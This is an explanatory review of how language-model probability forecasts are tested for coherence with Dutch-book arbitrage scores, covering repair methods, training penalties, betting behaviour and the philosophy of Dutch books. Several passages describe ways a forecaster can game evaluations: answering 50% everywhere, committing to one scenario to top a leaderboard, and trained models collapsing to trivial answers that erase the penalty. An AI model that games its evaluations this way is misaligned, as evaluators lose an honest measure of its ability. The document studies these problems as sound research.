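General ability can't be the whole explanation in the stock experiment. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model more than a year old when the results came out. It beat Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are all stronger in most respects. But Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some models may have reasoned more than others before each answer. Extra reasoning might improve both scores, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

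### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

A correlation between models doesn't tell us what would happen if someone took one model and made it more consistent. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system they called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it works as follows:

1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks the underlying model for a probability for each.
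3. It finds the prices to which an opponent would move the markets to guarantee the largest profit. These prices are coherent.
4. It returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

The process can also be repeated, with each round correcting the forecaster produced by the previous one. The computation required grows quickly with each round, so the tests covered up to four rounds, on GPT-4o-mini, with only the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks.

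The system became more consistent on the checks it used. The gain was largest for Negation and smallest for ExpEvidence. When it used Negation and Paraphrase together, it improved on both. But neither its consistency on other checks nor its Brier score reliably improved.

The system was not guaranteed to improve even on its own check. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. For the original question, the system compares 50% with 60% and answers about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it compares 60% with 70% and answers about 65%. The two answers still differ by ten points.

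The lack of any gain in accuracy is compatible with the logarithmic score, which equals an improvement that is guaranteed however events turn out. The guarantee covers the whole group of questions, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from the group. If a model gives a claim 90% and its negation 30%, the repaired forecasts are about 82% and 18%. If the claim is true, the total log score for the two questions rises from −0.46 to −0.39, but the score for the claim alone falls from −0.11 to −0.20, because the repair moved the model's first answer towards its less accurate second one. If the claim is false, the returned answer improves, but the system can't determine from the logic of negation which case it is in.

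The guaranteed improvement is also small unless the forecasts are badly inconsistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the matching result for squared errors. Replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, lowers the total squared error by at least that squared distance, whatever the outcome. Making the forecasts coherent requires changing at least one of them by the linear score s or more, but none has to change by more than s. The guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, averaged over n answers, is therefore between s²/n and s².

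For 14 answers with a score of 0.2, roughly Mistral Small's average, the guaranteed improvement in Brier score is between 0.003 and 0.04. The Brier scores of all 15 models spanned only 0.019, so contradictions could explain a meaningful share of that model's inaccuracy. For a score of 0.01, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.0001. When two fairly coherent models differ in accuracy, the cause is therefore almost certainly something other than their contradictions.

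Dragonevskiy tried this kind of repair on the raw answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to 412 statements about the real world. The repair raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% when a claim was paired with its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% when the same claim appeared in two forms that should have received the same answer.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains why logic gives so little guidance here. Suppose one event can happen only if another does, and a model gives the narrower event 50% and the broader one 40%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both, but the model could equally keep the 40% and lower the 50% to match, and many other pairs would also be coherent. The paper argues for reconciling the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts. That could improve accuracy, because one forecast may rest on a fact that the other overlooked.

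### Two cheap ways to be coherent

Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster could pass Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence by answering 50% to everything. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%, its probabilities for two paraphrases agree, and the average of 50% and 50% is 50%. By the rules of the other checks, the same forecaster also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr. It fails only But, Cond and CondCond. Passing Cond, for example, would require 50% times 50% to equal 50%.

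On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails were the three most strongly correlated with accuracy. That may not be a coincidence, since a model with no forecasting skill will still do well on Negation if its forecasts stay close to 50%.

Like the forecaster who was sure that every stock would rise by 150%, a forecaster can pass every possible consistency check by choosing one complete story about the future and answering 0% or 100% to every question according to that story. Adding more checks can expose a forecaster that always answers 50%, but it can never expose this one, because the checks only compare answers with each other.

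The 14 stock events show the difference. The Brier scores marked "about" assume that returns follow a normal curve.

| Forecaster | Linear score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Certain that the return will be between 0 and 1 | 0 | about 0.38 |
| 25% for each range | 0 | 0.214 |
| Normal-curve probabilities | 0 | about 0.205 |

The first forecaster scores worse on coherence than all 15 real models because the probabilities it gives to its four ranges add up to 200%. The second has a perfect coherence score but is by far the least accurate of the four forecasters.

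An accuracy test can also reward this kind of certainty when many of its questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, gives the example of someone in 2023 who is forecasting US politics in 2025 and thinks either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would spread the probability over both results, but one trying to top the ranking does better to pick a winner and answer every question as though that candidate had won. Half the time, this strategy will score very well. Its answers can also be perfectly coherent, so a consistency score wouldn't detect it.

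Kato describes a milder version of the problem, in which a forecaster gives the same coherent set of average probabilities in every case, like the constant 30% forecast of rain.

### Training against an opponent

Both kinds of empty coherence have occurred in practice. Andrews proposed using guaranteed profit as a penalty when training language models, and Dragonevskiy tested the effects of such a penalty on small open models.

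The first of these training experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. Four control runs trained the model only on facts, teaching it to answer "yes" or "no" correctly. Another four runs used the same material but added a penalty equal to the profit an ideal opponent could guarantee from two kinds of bet. One kind combined bets on a claim and its negation, and the other combined bets on the same claim in two question formats.

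On claims outside the training set, the median profit from negation bets fell from 0.237 to 0.003. At 0.237, the probabilities given to a claim and its negation typically add up to about 47 percentage points more or less than 100%. At 0.003, the total is off by less than one point. But the penalised model answered 79% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 86% for the control. It also did much worse on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from a series of pairs.

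The runs behind these averages differed. One worked as intended, with little incoherence and about the same accuracy as the control. In two of the four, the model's performance on chained comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 50%. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Either form removes the penalty without the model having to learn anything about the claims.

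The second experiment added a penalty equal to the squared error of the model's probability for each statement in the bets whose truth was known. Statements about fictional cases were exempt because 50% was often a reasonable answer. Ten runs used this version, with a weaker profit penalty than before.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Negation profit | New facts correct | Chained comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
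| Before training | 0.237 | 55% | 72–73% |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: with profit penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: with profit penalty and truth term | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs were stable, and a ninth narrowly missed the standard. The truth term is probably the main reason, because four more runs that combined it with the original, stronger profit penalty were also accurate on average. The way the final model was chosen may also have helped. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and kept the best one, judged partly on accuracy, which would help to avoid a collapsed model.

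A later comparison separated the effects of the truth term and the profit penalty. The truth term alone cut the negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, since a model that learns that a claim is true and its negation false also learns to give them probabilities that add up to 1. It did not reduce disagreements between formats, which fell only when the profit penalty was present.

In these experiments, coherence and accuracy could change separately, and sometimes in opposite directions. Removing nearly all the measured incoherence left accuracy on new facts about the same, since the difference between 85% and 83% is smaller than the spread between runs. In the control groups, training on facts alone raised accuracy by around 30 percentage points but made the model less coherent.

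Results on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, were mixed. With the settings from the smaller model, the profit from negation fell from 0.118 in the control group to zero. The profit from disagreements between formats roughly halved, narrowly missing the target that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. But one of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, another narrowly failed the stability test, and only the other two were healthy. In a small follow-up, two runs used a weaker profit penalty and two used a stronger truth term, and all four stayed healthy. This suggests that the balance between the terms needs adjusting for each model, but two runs per change are too few to show what the right balance is.

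The 7B model's good score was also misleading before any such training. In an initial survey, its median incoherence on a pool of logical questions was almost exactly zero, compared with 0.024 for the 1.5B model. Dragonevskiy later measured how far each model's probabilities were from 50%, on a scale from 0 (an even chance) to 1 (complete certainty). The 7B model was close to 1 on almost everything, including invented cases for which it had no information, so its apparent coherence was largely a result of its confidence. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than about fictional ones, as a sensible forecaster would be.

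### Training on outcomes instead

Another approach is to train a model to be accurate and then check whether it has become more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions that they generated from news articles and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended only on each question's outcome and the probability the model had given, so it did not compare one answer with another.

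The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on their test of 302 later questions, despite being about a fifteenth of the size. They then gave it the long-range consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had released. Its average logarithmic score improved by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Their main text gives the improvement as 44%, but that doesn't match their detailed results. Its score on Paleka and colleagues' other metric, which is based on simulated frequencies, improved by only 4%.

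| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Nine of the ten checks improved, though CondCond hardly moved, and Negation got 46% worse. The form of the training questions may have contributed, because nearly all of them asked the model to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and to say how likely that answer was to be right. This gave the model little practice at estimating the probability of both an event and its negation. The result fits the correlations from 2024, in which Negation was a poor guide to accuracy on news questions. Someone who judged this model by Negation alone would have concluded that training made it a worse forecaster.

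Better calibration doesn't seem to reliably improve coherence either. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou introduced CoherenceBench, which tests whether a model's confidence in its answers behaves like a probability. Many common confidence measures looked well calibrated but still broke the rules of probability. In 31% of cases, models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions. Common methods for reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

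Matta and colleagues then trained a model with a direct penalty for exposure to Dutch books, using four kinds of logical relation. It became more coherent than a model fine-tuned on the Brier score, including on material unlike its training data.

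## Are a model's stated probabilities the prices of a single bettor?

Suppose Alice gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a two-party election, and Bob gives the Republicans 60%. An opponent can sell each of them, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if their favoured party wins. The opponent takes in $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. Neither Alice nor Bob is incoherent, because the bets would reveal an inconsistency only if one person had been willing to bet at both prices at the same time.

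An arbitrage score treats all of a model's answers as the prices of a single bettor. That assumption needs testing for language models, because a model usually starts each conversation with no record of the others, its answers often involve some randomness, and the probabilities it states may not match the way it acts.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

*From Prompts to Posteriors* compares answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. It uses 30 groups of related questions built from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Ten groups test negation, ten test paraphrase, and ten test consequence (here, that a harder target can't be more likely than an easier one). The models tested are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B.

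When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the judgments were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. These are some of Gemini's answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
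| Will Russia hold 70% or more of the Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll "reach four figures"? | 10% |

When the related questions came one after another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen.

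The first set of rates probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Any deviation counted as a failure, so a total of 101% counted the same as Gemini's 123% on Taiwan. Each consequence group had six targets, which gave a model 15 pairs to get wrong. One supposedly equivalent pair asked whether courts would "block" a rule and whether they would "strike down" the rule, though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But both settings used the same questions and standard, so these problems can't easily explain the large difference between the settings.

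A simpler explanation is that in a shared conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A model that has just given a blockade a 35% chance only has to subtract that from 100% to get the chance of no blockade. The researchers conclude that the models could apply the basic rules of probability but had no lasting record to apply them to. This fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that asking about all 14 stock events at once nearly eliminated incoherence.

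Asking both questions in one conversation may hide a disagreement without resolving it, though. Suppose Gemini always made its second answer about Taiwan consistent with its first. If asked about a blockade first, it would give 35% for a blockade and then 65% for no blockade. If asked about no blockade first, it would give 88% for no blockade and then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but the two probabilities of a blockade would differ by 23 percentage points.

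### One model, two authors

Dragonevskiy proves that a model can be incoherent in this way even if it has learned its training text perfectly. The proof uses a hypothetical collection of text by two writers who each have consistent views but disagree with each other.

Suppose two writers disagree about whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and each has written 100 passages about it. The first always says that it did, and writes 70 of the passages formally and 30 casually. The second always says that it did not, and writes 30 formally and 70 casually. The claim that the bridge opened before 1900 therefore appears in 70 of the 100 formal passages and 30 of the 100 casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 70% chance when the question is formal and a 30% chance when it is casual.

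An opponent can buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 30 cents in a casual conversation and sell one for 70 cents in a formal conversation. The payouts cancel, so the opponent keeps 40 cents whether or not the bridge opened before 1900. In general, the two prices are (1 − ρ)/2 and (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ (0.4 here) measures how closely style is tied to author.

Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the profit as ρ, the full gap between the prices, because it assumes one whole ticket in each style. The linear score is half the gap, or 0.20, because the opponent has traded two tickets.

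The model is coherent within either style. After a formal question, for example, it gives the claim 70% and its negation 30%. More data or a larger model wouldn't make the two styles agree, since this model already predicts the text perfectly. Training on text prediction never compares a model's answers to the same question in two styles. Dragonevskiy argues that only a training term that makes this comparison can bring the answers into agreement. The training experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since disagreements between formats fell only when the profit penalty was present.

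The theorem does not establish how large these gaps are in real models. Dragonevskiy measured the gaps in four small models by asking for the same judgments in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

| Model | Average profit per unit of total stake | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.064 | 13.3% |
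| SmolLM3-3B | 0.070 | 7.5% |

An average profit of 0.151 means the two formats typically differed by about 30 percentage points, and a profit above 0.25 means they differed by more than 50. The 7B model did worse than the 3B model, so greater size alone did not make the formats agree.

The 7B model's incoherence was concentrated in a few subjects. On capital cities and people's ages, bets on negations and paraphrases had a median profit of about zero. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, the medians were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Profits this high require extreme contradictions, such as near-certainty about both a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy attributes them to the model's poor knowledge of these subjects.

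These results match what the theorem leads us to expect, but they don't show that disagreement between authors caused them. Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after collecting the data. The language and the form of the answer also changed together, so a model that was simply worse at Russian could have produced a similar gap.

### Is the wording evidence?

The model that imitates the two authors can reasonably be defended as coherent, because style was evidence about who was writing in the text it learned from. "70% if the passage is formal" and "30% if it is casual" are conditional probabilities, and a coherent person can hold both. A bet conditional on the passage being formal is called off if the passage is casual. Since each passage has only one style, the two bets are never both in force, and nobody can make a sure profit from them.

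A user can make both bets binding by asking the question twice. The user's choice of style is also not evidence of when the bridge opened. Dragonevskiy accepts that the model's inference about the text is correct, but argues that it is the wrong one for an assistant to make. The two prices need to match only if whoever deploys the model has declared the two ways of asking equivalent.

Two clerks at different branches of a bank may each quote a reasonable price given their different information, but the bank still loses money to a customer who trades with both. Similarly, the gap between 70% and 30% means that a user's answer depends on something that should not matter. This is a serious fault in a forecaster, though it doesn't prove that the model reasons badly about text.

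Testers need to decide in advance which changes to a prompt should leave the probability the same, and this isn't always obvious. The remark about coffee in Andrews and Sarkar's tests clearly had nothing to do with stock returns, but a news headline about the company might be good evidence, so a model that changes its forecast after reading one may be behaving sensibly.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing coherence only within that role. Someone who prompts a model for an optimistic investor's view and then for a pessimist's is asking for different answers, so it would be odd to count the difference as an error.

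Giving a model a fixed role removes that explanation, but it does not make the model coherent. In the experiment with separate conversations, every question came with the same instruction telling the model it was an expert predictor of future events, and the answers still contradicted one another.

### Do models bet at the probabilities they state?

A model's stated probability is only a hypothetical price, because the model usually hasn't been asked to trade at it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) checked whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would bet in line with their own forecasts.

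The first test used a fair coin. Each model had $100 to bet, and market prices implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Since the true chance is 50%, the model should bet on the underpriced side. Most of the models understood the task, since six of the seven always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount.

The researchers then obtained each model's probabilities for real questions from Metaculus, showed it the market's prices and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 80% should bet on it if the price is 60 cents and against it if the price is 90 cents. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time.

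The market price is evidence that the models had not seen when they made their forecasts, which could explain some of the smaller bets. A forecaster whose estimate is 80% might reasonably move down to 65% after seeing a price of 60 cents, and so bet less. But to bet on the other side, it would have to move below 60%, past the market's estimate, and the price alone is no reason to do that.

Something stable other than the model's stated probability was driving its bets. The researchers ran the test with two goals, one that valued every dollar equally and one that valued each extra dollar less as the total grew. The directions of a model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%.

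Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a closer match using medical cases. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then tested two properties that should hold for almost any reasonable set of preferences, so they did not have to assume how the model weighed a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

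The first was whether the stated probability contained everything the model's choice revealed about the patient. Suppose a model gives 30% to many patients but diagnoses the illness in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's choices contain information that it left out of the 30%. A statistical test found some of this information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but the amount was often small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

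The second test was whether a model's choices shifted consistently as its stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. The results for the other six were compatible with a weak relationship.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise and compared their bets with the best possible bets, while Yamin and colleagues allowed for unknown preferences and some randomness. Yamin and colleagues also used some newer models. The results suggest that how useful a stated probability is as a guide to a model's decisions can depend on the setting.

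Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence by checking whether each probability matched the average of the probabilities the model gave after learning one more fact about the patient. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on incoherent probabilities, and it can presumably also state coherent probabilities that have little to do with its actions.

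### Goldstein's argument about sampled answers

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are incoherent because of how they produce answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system around it either picks the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. He argues that choosing the most likely answer to a question about probability is different from working out how likely the event is.

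Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that the model is divided between three views of their chances. Each view is coherent.

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the system picks the most likely answer, it will give 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first view has the most weight. But the second and third views both put "A or B" at 30%, and their combined weight is 0.6. The system will therefore give 30% for "A or B", even though its answers for A and B add up to 70%.

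Goldstein imagines a casino that trades $100 tickets at these prices. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Dividing that loss by the $300 total face value of the three tickets gives a linear score of about 0.133.

Drawing answers at random doesn't solve the problem, because with these weights three independent draws would add up correctly only about 17% of the time. A person divided between the same three views could avoid the loss by averaging them, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

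Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. A model divided between several rankings of three options can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, just as a majority of voters can. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with.

The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they reflect the logical connections between the questions, and that the model is uncertain enough about which answer to give. In Goldstein's general version of the example, each view must have less than half the weight. The title's "never" is therefore stronger than the argument supports, and Goldstein considers three ways to avoid the conclusion.

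The casino example assumes that each question is asked in a new conversation. If the answers for A and B are already in the conversation, a capable model can add them up. Goldstein suggests that we might then think of each conversation as having its own agent, which disappears when the conversation ends. Gemini and Gemma's low failure rates when questions are asked in the same conversation support this view. But Goldstein wonders whether we would call a person rational if their bets were coherent only when they remembered their earlier ones.

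The probabilities a language model assigns to words, or patterns deeper in its network, might be coherent beliefs even when its final answers are incoherent. Goldstein replies that these would not be beliefs in the usual sense, because a person's beliefs combine with their desires to produce actions, whereas a language model's output depends on which words are likely. The model's actions would also still be incoherent.

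Researchers can measure these internal probabilities. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities that the models gave to words such as "yes" and "no" instead of sampling answers, so sampling can't explain the large gaps between formats. The gaps show that Goldstein's assumption of semantic coherence, which is generous to the models, was false for the models tested.

A model could average the three views internally and then assign nearly all its probability to writing "21%". Goldstein thinks training discourages this, because text about probabilities is as varied as any other text and a good predictor has to spread its probability over many possible continuations. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers exactly across Andrews and Sarkar's five runs. If that reflects the model's underlying probabilities, it usually put nearly all of its probability on one number, and its remaining incoherence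 would need a different explanation from Goldstein's.

The argument is most useful as a warning about single answers. If a model's word probabilities were semantically coherent, the average of many sampled answers would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, and the Dutch book would disappear. Any incoherence that remains after averaging must have a cause other than random variation between answers.

### Is the fault in the model, the system or the measurement?

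A Dutch book shows that recorded numbers are incoherent, but the incoherence may come from how researchers obtained them. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first set of results because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. In another case, a template for reasoning models took the place of the first word of the reply, where the program expected to find the answer. A third format, in which the model chose a numbered option, gave answers that barely correlated with those from the other two and flipped after an irrelevant introduction. A routine check for valid answers missed all three problems, which were discovered because the prices differed so much between formats.

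Probabilities read directly from a model's output can also depend on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five models had already given and measured how likely each model was to write the same words after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, even though the answers and their correctness were unchanged. This kind of score partly measures how natural the wording is in its context, so it can be a poor estimate of the probability that a claim is true.

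Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models. Well-calibrated methods often gave the same answer a different confidence when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. They point out that stability is not enough either, since a method that always reports the same number is perfectly stable.

Pal and colleagues suspect that the way they measured confidence and the models' own behaviour both contributed to the mismatches they found. Different methods of obtaining a model's confidence gave different results, so the methods can't all be measuring the same underlying belief. The models may also have no fixed confidence to measure.

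Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible source | Example | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The program reads the wrong word as the answer | Obtain the same judgment in a second way |
| Model | A formal question gets 70% and a casual one 30% | Average repeated answers to each wording, with everything else fixed |
| Deployed system | Separate conversations share no record | Test the finished product with its usual instructions, sampling and memory |

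The right fix depends on the cause of the inconsistency. Better code can fix a misread answer, and training may bring a model's answers to different wordings closer together. A deployed system could also keep its forecasts in a shared record, even if the model inside it remained inconsistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* recommends an explicit record of this kind for AI systems that do scientific research over many conversations. The record would give the system one set of prices, but someone would still have to decide whether to record the probability of a Taiwan blockade as 35% or 12%.

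## Why should a guaranteed loss count against a set of beliefs?

Suppose one person, at one moment, gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election, and will bet at the matching prices. De Finetti's theorem implies that an opponent could make a sure profit from that person. But the theorem is only about prices, so it takes a further argument to conclude that the person's beliefs are irrational.

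Philosophers call this the Dutch book argument. Besides the theorem, it needs these premises:

1. A person's credences fix the prices at which bets are fair for them.
2. The fair price is the same whether they are buying or selling.
3. Money matters to them linearly, so winning $2 is exactly twice as good as winning $1.
4. Bets that are fair one by one are also fair together.
5. If a set of fair bets produces a sure loss, there is a fault in the person's beliefs.

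The philosopher Alan Hájek sets out a similar argument in a survey of the debate. He accepts the theorem but reports objections to nearly every other part of the argument.

### From credences to prices

A bet's price can differ from a credence even when nothing is wrong with the credence. In one of Hájek's examples, you think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know, because it is good at hiding surveillance. Your credence that you will find out, given that it is spying, is therefore low. Now consider a bet that you will find out, which is called off if the CIA isn't spying. You should value this bet highly, because once you learn that its condition has been met, you have found out. The Cond check also uses bets that are called off if a condition fails, so it could go wrong on a question such as whether a secret weapons programme, if there is one, will become public.

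Another problem is that the price a bettor considers fair can depend on how we describe the bet. Someone who gives the Democrats 60% expects a $1 ticket on them to pay 60 cents on average, so 60 cents looks fair. But we can also describe buying the ticket at that price as gaining 40 cents if the Democrats win and losing 60 cents if they don't. These balance if the chance of losing is 40%. The 60/60 bettor thinks the Democrats have a 60% chance of losing, so by this calculation the ticket loses 12 cents on average. It breaks even only at a price of 50 cents, and so does the Republican ticket. A bettor who calculated this way would quote 50 cents for each, and no opponent could exploit those prices, although the credences behind them still add up to 120%.

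The usual rule for pricing bets assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the Dutch-book argument is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with drawing attention to this assumption. Researchers who compute arbitrage scores avoid the problem by defining the price as the stated probability. A sure loss then shows only that the stated probabilities are inconsistent, and it takes a further argument to reach any conclusion about beliefs.

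The remaining assumptions about prices are also idealised. The seller of a bet is paid immediately and the buyer has to wait for any payout, so a person may reasonably quote different prices for buying and selling the same bet. The value of money to a person isn't always proportional to the amount, either. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) describes someone who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a $6 cab. This person would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows six, and would take the same bet on a five. Their beliefs about the die are sound, but they would refuse to make both bets because losing both would mean walking home.

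One reply is to replace dollars with units of utility, which measure how much the person values each result. The usual way to define these units goes back to Ramsey. If someone's preferences obey certain rules, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility with coherent probabilities. Hájek points out that this result is already an argument for coherence, so it may make the Dutch book unnecessary. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that both arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of what we have reason to believe.

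### Are fair bets still fair together?

The earlier tournament example shows where the argument adds up bets. The forecaster gave Brazil a 15% chance of winning, Argentina 15%, and "Brazil or Argentina" 40%. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins.

| Winner | Brazil ticket | Argentina ticket | Both single tickets | "Brazil or Argentina" ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Argentina | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
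| Another team | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let V stand for the value that the person puts on a ticket or a set of tickets. To show that credences in rival events must add up, the argument needs two equalities:

V(Brazil) + V(Argentina) = V(both single tickets) = V(Brazil or Argentina)

The equality on the right is hard to deny, because the two single tickets together pay the same as the combined ticket. The equality on the left is the package principle, the assumption that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth alone.

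Frederic Schick attacked this assumption in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). As Armendt presents the objection, a person could value each single ticket at 15 cents but the pair at 40 cents, the same as the combined ticket. The pair and the combined ticket pay the same, so the person would be valuing equal payouts equally. If an opponent offered them the whole Dutch book at once, they would see that the payouts cancelled, leaving them 10 cents poorer, and they would decline. Their values contradict each other only if we assume that the pair must be worth the sum of the single tickets, 30 cents.

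Even in ordinary cases, the value of one bet can depend on another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing a bet on Labour makes him less confident about her mood. We could limit the argument to bets that don't interfere with each other, but then it wouldn't show that every incoherent set of credences is irrational.

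Armendt replies that the natural reasons for rejecting the package principle are also reasons for rejecting the argument's earlier assumption that a person's fair odds don't depend on the size of the stake. Someone who dislikes the risk of losing two bets at once should also dislike doubling the stake on one bet. He thinks a critic who objects in this way is rejecting the whole idea of measuring beliefs by bets, and has not found a mistake in the reasoning.

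This answer works well for the bus fare case, where two bets together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, but it is less helpful for the Brazil and Argentina case, where the pair is worth more. Armendt concedes that his reply doesn't cover cases like this, though he finds plausible examples harder to construct. One example is a person who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrower ones that together cover the same risks.

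The principle can fail when there are infinitely many choices. Hájek describes a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat any finite number without penalty, but must leave the Garden of Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the others, but she ends up much worse off if she eats them all. The arbitrage scores for language models use finite lists of questions, so they avoid this problem.

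Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues more generally that someone who reasons competently and prefers more money to less can be exploited only if they decide on each bet separately. If they considered all the bets together, they would refuse the losing combination. He therefore treats the Dutch-book argument as conditional advice that people should be coherent if they make their decisions one at a time.

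Rabinowicz thinks this advice has less force for bets offered at the same time, because a person can usually consider those together. But a language model often can't, since related questions may reach it in separate conversations. Deployed models therefore often meet the condition he attaches to the argument.

### Why would a sure loss show a fault?

Even if we grant the assumptions about prices and packages, a sure loss may not be a sign of bad beliefs. There may be no clever bookies, and a person who meets one can usually refuse to bet. A sure loss can also be the best choice available, since it is better to lose a penny for certain than to take a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. And a practical penalty doesn't have to reflect an intellectual mistake. Hájek reports an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortures anyone whose credences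 break the rules of probability. Incoherent credences would be unwise in that society, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with them as beliefs.

Some sure losses come from ignorance of the facts. The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, and on a common philosophical view they could not have been different planets, so a bet that they are different must lose. But people could once reasonably be unsure whether they were the same. A sure loss therefore counts against a set of beliefs only if a person could in principle discover it by reasoning alone.

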